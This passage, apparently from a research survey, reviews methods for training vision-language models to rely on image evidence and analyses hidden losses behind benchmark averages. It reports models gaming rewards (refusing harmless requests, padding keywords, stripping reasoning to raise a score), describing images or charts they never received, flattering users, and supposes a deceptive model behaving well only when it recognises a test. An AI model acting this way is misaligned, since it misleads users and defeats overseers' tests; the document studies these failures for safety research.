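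The lack of descriptions at test is unlikely to explain the difference, because these models reached at most 65.5% even with descriptions. The images, questions, reward and number of steps were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that an available shortcut reduces what a model learns from its images, although these models still learned something from them.

The skill carried over to the 600 pairs of coordinate plots that Ye and colleagues had built earlier as a test, where pair accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8% in 100 steps. Accuracy changed by at most 5.3 points on tables and on plots that mark the value to read. The image encoder stayed frozen, so the language model had learned to use the same visual information better.

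### Mixing constructed and ordinary questions

Developers need models that can do more than read coordinate grids, so Ye and colleagues mixed the constructed questions with ordinary ones from ViRL39K and trained on each mixture for 30 steps. The first results column shows the change in accuracy at finding and reading the target in 20-point scenes. The second shows accuracy on ordinary questions held out from training. The untrained model scored 50.9% on these held-out questions.

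| Share of constructed questions | Finding the target | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 points | 54.8% |
| One third | +27.5 points | 51.9% |
| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% |

When one third of the training questions were constructed, the model made more than 80% of the full gain and did not fall below its starting level on ordinary questions, though it scored about three points lower on them than with ordinary training alone. Training only on constructed questions lowered the score by nine points, mostly on multiple-choice questions. The constructed questions all ask for a number or a label, so the model may simply have lost practice at choosing among lettered options. Each row comes from a single run.

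The first row shows that it is not enough for a question to require the image. On the ordinary questions, having the image raised the untrained model's chance of a correct answer by 12.6 points on average. But training on those questions did not improve the model's ability to find a described point in a crowded plot. A question has to require the particular skill the developer wants to improve.

These images are also very simple, and all the models trained on them are Qwen2.5-VL models with three or seven billion parameters. Because a program places every point in the images, it can compute the right answer to any question about them. With a photograph, someone has to establish what it shows and check that the answer can't be guessed. Ye and colleagues name natural images as the next test of their approach.

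### Rewarding a response for depending on the image

The other approach keeps ordinary questions and changes what training reinforces. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 wrong answers from a small model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, adds a term to the GRPO objective:

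objective = GRPO objective + γ × KL[π(o | q, I) ‖ π(o | q, I_mask)]

Here π(o | q, I) is the probability the model gives response o when it has question q and image I. I_mask is the same image with about 60% of its patches covered at random. The KL divergence is the average, over the model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability with the full image and its probability with the masked one. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the response contributes log 4, or 1.39. If the mask doesn't change the probability, the response contributes zero. The weight γ is about 0.01 or 0.02.

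A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 61.7% on eight benchmarks with PAPO and 58.8% with plain GRPO. Most of the difference comes from one counting test, where accuracy was 16 points higher. The other scores were 1.3 points higher on average. The paper's headline improvements of 4.4% to 17.5% are relative to the baseline score. The 17.5% figure comes from a comparison with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in a run that broke down late in training. In a repeat of the error count, PAPO reduced misreadings by 30.5%.

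The added term measures how much the mask changes the response, regardless of whether the change is for the better. It therefore has the same weakness as image sensitivity, on which a model scores perfectly if it changes its answer with every new X-ray. The term also has no upper limit. When Wang and colleagues raised γ from 0.02 to 0.04 in a three-billion-parameter model, its average score fell from 49.9% to 34.4%. A larger model broke down at 0.02 and began to fill its reasoning with unrelated words. Penalizing randomness in the model's output, with and without the mask, prevented the breakdown at 0.02 but not at 0.04.

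Covering the whole image led to smaller gains and faster breakdowns than covering part of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a fully black image teaches the model to respond to the presence of an image, whatever the image shows.

### Hiding the region that should matter

A random mask covers the relevant object and the background alike. *Evidence-RL* (2026) describes a more targeted test, which hides the region that probably contains the evidence and checks whether the answer becomes less likely. The drop in support is

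s(region) = log π(answer | full image, question) − log π(answer | image without the region, question)

Hiding any part of an image may disturb a model, so the method also hides several other regions of similar size. It then compares the drops:

m = tanh((s_evidence − mean of s_other) / (standard deviation of s_other + ε))

The margin m lies between −1 and 1, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With R_ans as the score for correctness, the reward is

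R = R_ans × ½(1 + tanh(m / 0.2)) + 0.1 × m

These invented cases show how strongly the margin affects the reward. R_ans is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Answer | Margin m | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, depends strongly on the region | 0.9 | 1.09 |
| Correct, depends equally on all the regions | 0 | 0.50 |
| Correct, depends more on other regions | −0.3 | 0.02 |
| Wrong, depends strongly on the region | 0.9 | 0.09 |

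The reward can make training favor reading over guessing on guessable questions. In the earlier example, training favored guessing because guesses were right 65% of the time and answers from reading 55%. If answers from reading have a margin of 0.9 and guesses have a margin of 0, the average reward becomes 0.64 for reading and 0.33 for guessing.

*Evidence-RL* presents correctness as the dominant part of the reward, but the last two rows of the table show that a wrong answer that depends on the chosen region can earn more than a correct one that depends on another. The chosen region is a guess, because it comes from boxes that people drew around objects in a photo collection without any particular question in mind. If the box misses the relevant detail, a model that reads the right part of the image loses most of its reward. Still, the boxes are informative on average, since the mean margin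 was 0.268 with them and 0.015 with boxes around random objects.

Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B in this way raised its average score on nine benchmarks from 61.2% to 67.1%. Two other Qwen models gained an average of 1.3 and 4.6 points. For a fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers also retrained competing methods on the same data.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| Correctness reward only | 61.2% |
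| PAPO | 41.1% |
| Correctness and evidence margin | 73.8% |

PAPO did badly because the model fell into repetitive loops, and 58% of its responses reached the 24,000-token limit. The 11-point gain from the evidence margin probably overstates the improvement in vision. Before training, this model scored only 47.2% on HallusionBench, a yes-or-no benchmark, while the older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 65.4% in the same evaluation. The newer model may have failed to finish its answers or put them in the expected format, and training could have fixed that.

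The researchers also tried applying the margin to all of the written reasoning, averaged over its tokens. The model learned to raise the average by dropping connecting words, and its reasoning on counting questions shrank to 3.6 tokens. Training rewards were higher than before, but the benchmark gain was slightly smaller. They therefore apply the margin only to the final answer.

Training can also make a model rely too little on its prior knowledge. In one test, the models were given a blank image and asked whether the mass of a cement truck was 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The original model chose 20 tons, but the trained one replied that it could not tell from the image. *Evidence-RL* presents this as the intended behavior, but common knowledge is enough to answer the question without an image.

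### A description that can replace the image

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, have the model write down what it sees before it reasons. The description should contain everything needed to answer the question. To check this, they give the same model the question and the description without the image. The description c earns

r_visual = 1 if the answer from c and the question alone is correct, and 0 otherwise

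Li and colleagues reward the final answer separately, in the usual way. They calculate a separate advantage for each reward and combine the two advantages only in the update.

The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks. All the trained models used the same 47,000 questions.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | With the description reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5% | 47.1% | 48.8% |
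| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5% | 50.7% | 52.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

The description reward added between 1.5 and 3.5 points. Whether it made the models rely less on shortcuts is less clear. Li and colleagues counted how often a model answered correctly although its description was insufficient, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, this share was 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without it in the smaller Qwen model. In the larger one it was 8.7% either way. (The averages printed in the paper show a small improvement there, but they do not match its results for the individual benchmarks.)

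One reason may be that the reward doesn't measure whether the description matches the image. The model already has the question when it writes the description, so it can guess the answer and then describe a picture that fits. If the answer is easy to guess, even an empty description will often earn the reward. The reward is most useful on questions that are hard to answer without a good description, which are also the questions where an ordinary outcome reward favors reading the image.

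### Giving more credit to some words than others

Some methods leave the reward alone but, unlike GRPO, don't credit every token of an answer equally. In *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Huang and colleagues concentrate the update on the tokens that depend most on the image. Cho and colleagues apply a similar idea to questions with several images. Their method, CICA, looks for tokens that no single image can explain. For each token it calculates

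σ = log π(token | all images) − log π(token | the best single image)

where the best single image is the one that makes the token most likely. Suppose that two photographs show a room before and after someone moved a chair. The model writes "chair" with a probability of 0.90 given both photographs, 0.30 given the first alone and 0.88 given the second alone. Then σ is log(0.90/0.88), or 0.02, because the second photograph is enough. It writes "moved" with a probability of 0.60 given both, but only 0.15 or 0.20 given one. Then σ is log(0.60/0.20), or 1.10.

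CICA multiplies each token's advantage by a weight that rises with σ and averages 1 over the update. This gives "moved" more credit and "chair" less when the answer is correct, and penalizes tokens with a high σ more when it is wrong.

Cho and colleagues trained three models on 49,000 questions with several images each. They tested the models on ASTERISM, a benchmark from which they had removed questions answerable from a single image.

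| Model | Before training | GRPO | Best of four other methods | CICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.7% | 41.7% | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 58.7% | 57.8% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7% | 66.7% | 67.1% | 70.6% |

Plain GRPO barely helped, even though every training question came with several images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score dropped to 41.3% when σ's values were shuffled among the tokens to check that CICA's gain came from σ. Measuring σ against the text alone, which also gives extra credit to words that depend on just one image, resulted in a score of 44.4%.

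They also hid some of the images during testing. CICA's lead over the other methods was larger when all the images were visible than when only one was, as would be expected if it improved comparison between images. This result is more direct evidence of improved image use than the evidence for PAPO or Vision-SR1, which consists mostly of benchmark scores and judgments about errors or descriptions.

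Because the weights average 1, a lucky answer based on one image still gets as much total credit as a careful comparison. Like FaithRL's adjustment, CICA also has no effect on groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

### Crude checks and better judges

Each of these methods optimizes some measure of visual evidence, and a model can learn to score well on the measure without learning the skill it is meant to measure. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, using increasingly detailed rewards. Their models received an image with a request and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones.

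The simplest reward depended only on whether the model answered or refused, given a label for the request. The paper calls it "outcome-only", but it never checks whether an answer is correct, so it is cruder than the outcome rewards discussed so far. A second version also rewarded words that appear in a reference answer. A third added a bonus for naming things in the image and a penalty for words found in neither the reference nor a list of the image's contents. The bonus was

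1.5 × √(share of the listed items that the response mentions)

so naming a quarter of the items earned half of the maximum.

A large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged which responses gamed the reward, for instance by refusing a harmless request or giving a generic reply.

| Reward | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or refuse | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
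| With words from a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With words for things in the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Checking the answer's words reduced gaming, but the keyword check for visual evidence increased it again. Each increase was only 7 to 11 responses out of 320, so none is convincing on its own, but gaming rose in all four cases.

Larger models gamed every reward less, but they did not stop entirely. With the simplest reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses as worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning. With the reference answer included, the figure was still 26.4%.

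Another experiment replaced the keyword check with a language model that judged whether the image supported the response. Adding this judgment to the reward lowered gaming from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that whether a reward for visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the check is. That is plausible, but they tested the keyword check on the safety requests and the judge on questions about charts, so the difference between tasks could explain part of the result. They also used the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, both as the judge in training and to detect gaming, so the trained model may partly have learned to satisfy that particular judge.

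### Choosing between new questions and new rewards

Constructed questions take work before training, while the other methods add computation to every step.

| Method | What it needs besides questions and answers | Extra work during training |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed scenes | A program that draws scenes and computes answers | None |
| PAPO | Nothing | Another pass over each response, with the masked image |
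| Evidence-RL | Boxes around objects | Another pass for each hidden region |
| Vision-SR1 | Nothing | A second answer to each question: 13 hours instead of 10.5 for 20 steps |
| CICA | Questions with several images | Another pass for each image, about 9% of a training step |

None of them slows down the finished model, although Vision-SR1 trains it to write a description before each answer.

PAPO is the easiest to apply because it works with almost any set of questions about images. Vision-SR1 suits images whose relevant content can be described in words, which may exclude fine differences in texture or shape. Evidence-RL needs the evidence to be in one place. Constructed questions are the most limited in what they can depict, but the idea also applies beyond images. EchoSpec's edited encyclopedia articles and OpenAI's tasks with missing charts or broken tools change what a correct answer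 requires, though both also change the reward.

The approaches also fail in different ways. A constructed task can teach too little, as when the model improved at coordinate plots but hardly at all at tables. It can also contain an accidental cue, or weaken other skills if the model trains on nothing else. A developer can guard against most of these problems by measuring how often the untrained model succeeds without the evidence and by keeping some ordinary questions in the training mixture.

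A reward for using evidence is harder to check in advance, because its weaknesses may appear only after a model is trained to maximize it. PAPO worked at one weight but failed at twice that weight. When the evidence margin covered the whole reasoning, rewards rose while the reasoning shrank to a few words. In both cases, the model was still rewarded for correct answers throughout training, but this did not prevent the failure.

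When developers cannot rewrite their questions, a targeted measure such as CICA's seems safer than a general reward for reacting to the image. It only redistributes the credit assigned for a correct or wrong answer, so a model cannot earn extra reward by raising σ. Developers could also use constructed questions for part of the training set and a modified update for the rest, but none of these studies tested that combination.

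## How an average score can hide a loss, and why it matters for safety

A benchmark score is an average over different kinds of question, so a gain on one kind can outweigh a loss on another. Suppose 70% of a test's questions can be answered from the text alone and the other 30% need the image. Training raises accuracy on the first kind from 50% to 80% and lowers it on the second from 60% to 40%, so the overall score rises from 53% to 68%. If only 20% of questions in actual use can be answered from the text alone, the same changes lower overall accuracy there from 58% to 48%.

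| | Answerable from the text | Needs the image | Average on the test | Average in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 60% | 53% | 58% |
| After training | 80% | 40% | 68% | 48% |

After training, the test average is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%, and the average in use is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%. The developer sees a 15-point improvement and the users get a 10-point decline. If m is the share of questions answerable from the text, the change in points is

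30m − 20(1 − m) = 50m − 20

so the trained model is worse wherever m is below 0.4.

A 70% share of text-answerable questions is realistic for some benchmarks. For about three quarters of the questions in the three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues cleaned, at least one of three models answered correctly without the image, though lucky guesses inflate that figure. The 20-point loss is less realistic, since Ye and colleagues measured a fall of four to five points in pair accuracy after their long training runs. With a 5-point loss, the change is 35m − 5, and the users in the example would gain two points on average. Only users with fewer than one text-answerable question in seven would be worse off.

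### Measurements that would reveal the loss

Reporting results separately for each kind of question would reveal the loss, but someone has to sort the questions first. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the developer runs a model once without images and treats every question it gets wrong as one that needs the image. If the model gets 80% of the text questions right and guesses 25% of the image questions right, this group contains 140 text questions and 225 image questions. If the sorting mistakes are unrelated to which questions the models get right later, accuracy in the group falls from 56% to 55%, so the 20-point loss appears as a drop of only one point. Running the model many times on each question without the image sorts the questions much more accurately.

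Comparing the two models question by question can reveal a loss without sorting the questions by type. The earlier model got 180 of the 300 image questions right and the trained one got 120, so at least 60 questions went from right to wrong, even though the total number of correct answers rose from 530 to 680. Researchers call such changes *negative flips*.

Some flips are due to chance. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time both before and after an update, comparing one answer from each version will show a negative flip 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, therefore asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as changed only if the difference was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points. The table compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5.

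| Test | Change in average | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Instruction following | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |

Chance does not explain these changes, because almost none appeared when Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random. They chose benchmarks because the models got many of the questions right only some of the time, so an ordinary benchmark might show fewer changes. The questions had no images, so the results concern hidden losses in general and not the use of evidence.

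A negative flip does not always mean a lost ability, either. On instruction following, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict scoring but only 0.04 points below when scoring tolerated formatting differences.

Developers also need to check how many questions the average covers. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) had a video model judge which of two clips was physically possible. They ran each test under four settings and left out tests where the verdicts split two against two. A change to the scoring software, with the model and clips unchanged, raised accuracy from 48.5% to 51.1%. But the number of correct verdicts fell from 228 to 226, because fewer tests produced a clear verdict (442 instead of 470). A rule that accepts any revision that doesn't lower accuracy would have accepted this one. Both scores are close to chance, so neither version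 did the task well, but the same thing could happen with a model that learns to abstain on the questions that need an image.

Counterfactual pairs come closest to identifying the cause. If the model's successes on the two versions of an image question are independent, pair accuracy in the example falls from 36% (0.6²) to 16% (0.4²). Better guessing from the text cannot offset this drop.

### Equal on the test, different in use

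Now suppose a different training run produces a model that correctly answers 65% of the text questions and 75% of the image questions. Its test average is also 68%, so the developer can't use that score to choose between the two trained models. But its average in use is 73%, compared with 48% for the first trained model.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Which model it produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

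They illustrate the idea with a standard epidemic model. At first, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits β = 1.2 and D = 1 as well as it fits β = 0.25 and D = 20. The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD, which is about 1.5% for the first pair and 48% for the second.

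Neural networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the standard test did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. In another experiment, the performance of ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a camera type not used in their training than on the standard test.

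The paper separates underspecification from cases in which a shortcut scores higher than the intended method. In the two-strategy formula, the shortcut scores higher when g exceeds a, and repeated training runs should then tend to learn it. Underspecification is the case where a = g, and chance determines which strategy a run learns. When several models tie, a developer can use an extra test to choose the one that reads its evidence, without giving up any benchmark score. When the shortcut scores higher, the developer has to accept a lower score or change the questions.

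In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for outcome rewards: two models can earn the same training reward and still differ on prompt formats that the training left out. In one of their experiments, GRPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on pathology questions from 43.0% to 48.1%. With reworded prompt templates, the trained model scored 41.4% and the original 42.4%, so the gain disappeared. On radiology questions, about half of the gain remained.

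### The safety argument

The concern about safety rests on four premises:

1. An outcome reward gives the same credit to every process that produces the same answers.
2. Developers decide which version of a model to keep by looking at scores with the same blind spot.
3. People rely on these models in cases where priors fail, such as unusual patients, changed software or new documents.
4. The people who oversee the models read their traces, which may not report what produced the answer.

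If all four premises hold, a model could become worse at using evidence in the cases where it matters most without its developer or overseers noticing. The premises don't establish that this happens, and the losses of grounding that researchers have measured so far are modest and depend on the training.

The first premise is true by definition if the reward depends only on the answer. It matters less than it may seem, because the reward still favors reading on questions where reading leads to the correct answer more often.

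The second describes common practice in research. *Don't stop me now* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers save several checkpoints during training and keep the one with the best validation score. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) follows this procedure and uses the checkpoint from step 100, which had the highest scores on a development set. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares choosing a checkpoint by exact-match accuracy, by agreement between checkpoints, and by the probability given to the validation answers. None of these three methods checks whether an answer depends on the evidence.

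There are exceptions. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that compresses the material a coding agent has to read. Its developers released the checkpoint from step 2,000 because it was the only one that passed four tests on real workloads, and they note that anyone going by the published scores would pick step 2,200. Choosing by score can also work by luck, as it would have in Ye and colleagues' long runs.

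Commercial developers look at far more than one score. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, including benchmarks, expert testing and trials with a small group of users. But in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the benchmark-style evaluations missed the problem and some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the user trials had gone well. Flattery is a different fault from neglecting evidence, but the case shows that a large collection of scores can miss a fault that none of them measures.

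There is good evidence for the third premise, that priors can mislead models. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) paired ordinary images with edited ones that break a familiar rule, for example by changing the number of wings on a bird. GPT-5 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly with the ordinary images and 46.7% with the edited ones. In 51.3% of its answers about the edited images, it reported what is normally true. The test is deliberately harsh, since the prompts reminded the models of the usual rule before asking the question. The two commercial models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also now well over a year old.

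Nobody has measured how often real users meet such cases. These cases are probably more common than their share of the population suggests, because people tend to look for evidence when what they already know does not settle the question. For example, a doctor may order a scan because the patient's history leaves the diagnosis uncertain.

The fourth premise claims only that traces may mislead, and mismatches between traces and answers are enough to support that. Asadi and colleagues also report that models' descriptions of images they had never received were not noticeably different from their descriptions of real images. To catch this, an overseer reading such a trace would have to check it against the image or find that there was none.

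### Four objections

Better benchmarks would expose the loss, as the measurements above do in the invented example. Even on benchmarks that need images, ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses them. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that seven models fell to near chance on three benchmarks when the image was removed, but that most stayed well above chance when it was blacked out or heavily blurred. Some of the accuracy on blurred images is legitimate, since a blurred photograph may still show whether it contains a bus. But a black image gives the model no more evidence than a missing one, so accuracy should have been about the same in both cases.

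Asadi and colleagues object that public benchmarks end up in the training data of later models, so each new benchmark soon goes out of date. They recommend private or regularly updated tests. Programs that generate counterfactual pairs can supply new questions indefinitely, at least for simple images.

The amount of testing required is another obstacle. Xu and Wu's comparison of three models took 135,000 requests. In *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to do less work when retesting programs that tell a model where to zoom in on a screenshot before it clicks. These programs raised accuracy by 10 to 18 points on one set of desktop tasks, but on another they made no difference or lowered it by up to 10 points. After a switch to a larger Claude model, the researchers detected no program that had changed from helpful to harmful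 or the reverse. In their method, the new model rereads the old model's zoomed views. This led to decisions at least as good as those from partial retests that took more work. The result is mildly reassuring, but because the researchers detected no reversals, the study could not show whether the method would catch one.

Another objection is that larger models lose less. Ye and colleagues' experiments cannot settle this, because only their smaller model trained long enough to show a late decline. Among finished models, size has no consistent effect. In Sun and colleagues' test with edited images, the larger model did better in two of three open model families, by 9 and 10 points, but did worse by 9 points in the third, Gemma-3.

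The results of training may depend less on the random seed in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained from different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. But models that agree can still all rely on the same shortcut.

Developers also combine outcome rewards with other rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company rewards. Extra rewards help if they depend on the evidence, like OpenAI's reward for admitting that an image is missing. A reward for pleasing users does not depend on the evidence and may even weaken the other rewards, as happened in the GPT-4o update when OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and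 thumbs-down reactions.

The most interesting objection is that relying on a good prior is often rational. Suppose that 5% of scans are abnormal and that a model reads any scan correctly 90% of the time. On 1,000 scans, two policies give these results.

| Policy | Abnormal scans missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "normal" | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Report what the scan seems to show | 5 | 95 | 90% |

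Even after an abnormal reading, the chance that the scan really is abnormal is only 45/(45 + 95), or 32%. The most accurate policy is therefore to answer "normal" every time, and a right-or-wrong reward will train a model to do so. But if a missed abnormality does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, always answering "normal" does 500 units of harm, while following the reading does 145. The objection is correct about accuracy, but accuracy is the wrong goal when some mistakes are much worse than others.

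The example also suggests how to tell sensible use of priors from neglect of the evidence. If the model read scans correctly 99% of the time, an abnormal reading would mean an 84% chance of a real abnormality, and the most accurate answer would change to "abnormal". A model that weighs its prior against the evidence should change its answer when the evidence is clear enough, while one that neglects the evidence will give the same answer however clear the scan is.

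### Neglect and deception

A model that describes a missing chart misleads its user, and OpenAI counts such responses as deceptive. The *GPT-5 System Card* defines a deceptive response as one that misrepresents the model's actions or internal reasoning. That definition does not require intent to mislead.

Deliberate deception is a stronger claim, because it would mean that the model represents the chart as missing, or its answer as coming from somewhere else, and says otherwise to create a false belief. The experiments on evidence do not show this. They change or remove the evidence and record the answers, and a model that carries on as if the chart were there would produce the same results. Miah and colleagues' finding that models rarely mention unsuitable images they can recognize comes closest, but asking the models to classify the images may have prompted a check they would not have made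 on their own.

OpenAI warns that reinforcement learning can teach models to trick fallible graders even when their internal reasoning indicates uncertainty. To show that this had happened with missing evidence, researchers would need signs that the model had recognized the gap, such as a reasoning trace that notes a missing chart followed by an answer that describes it. Whether a model is deceptive or merely neglects its evidence also affects how far developers can trust their tests. Swapped images and counterfactual pairs should expose neglect, because it should occur during tests too, but a deceptive model might use the evidence carefully whenever it recognized a test.
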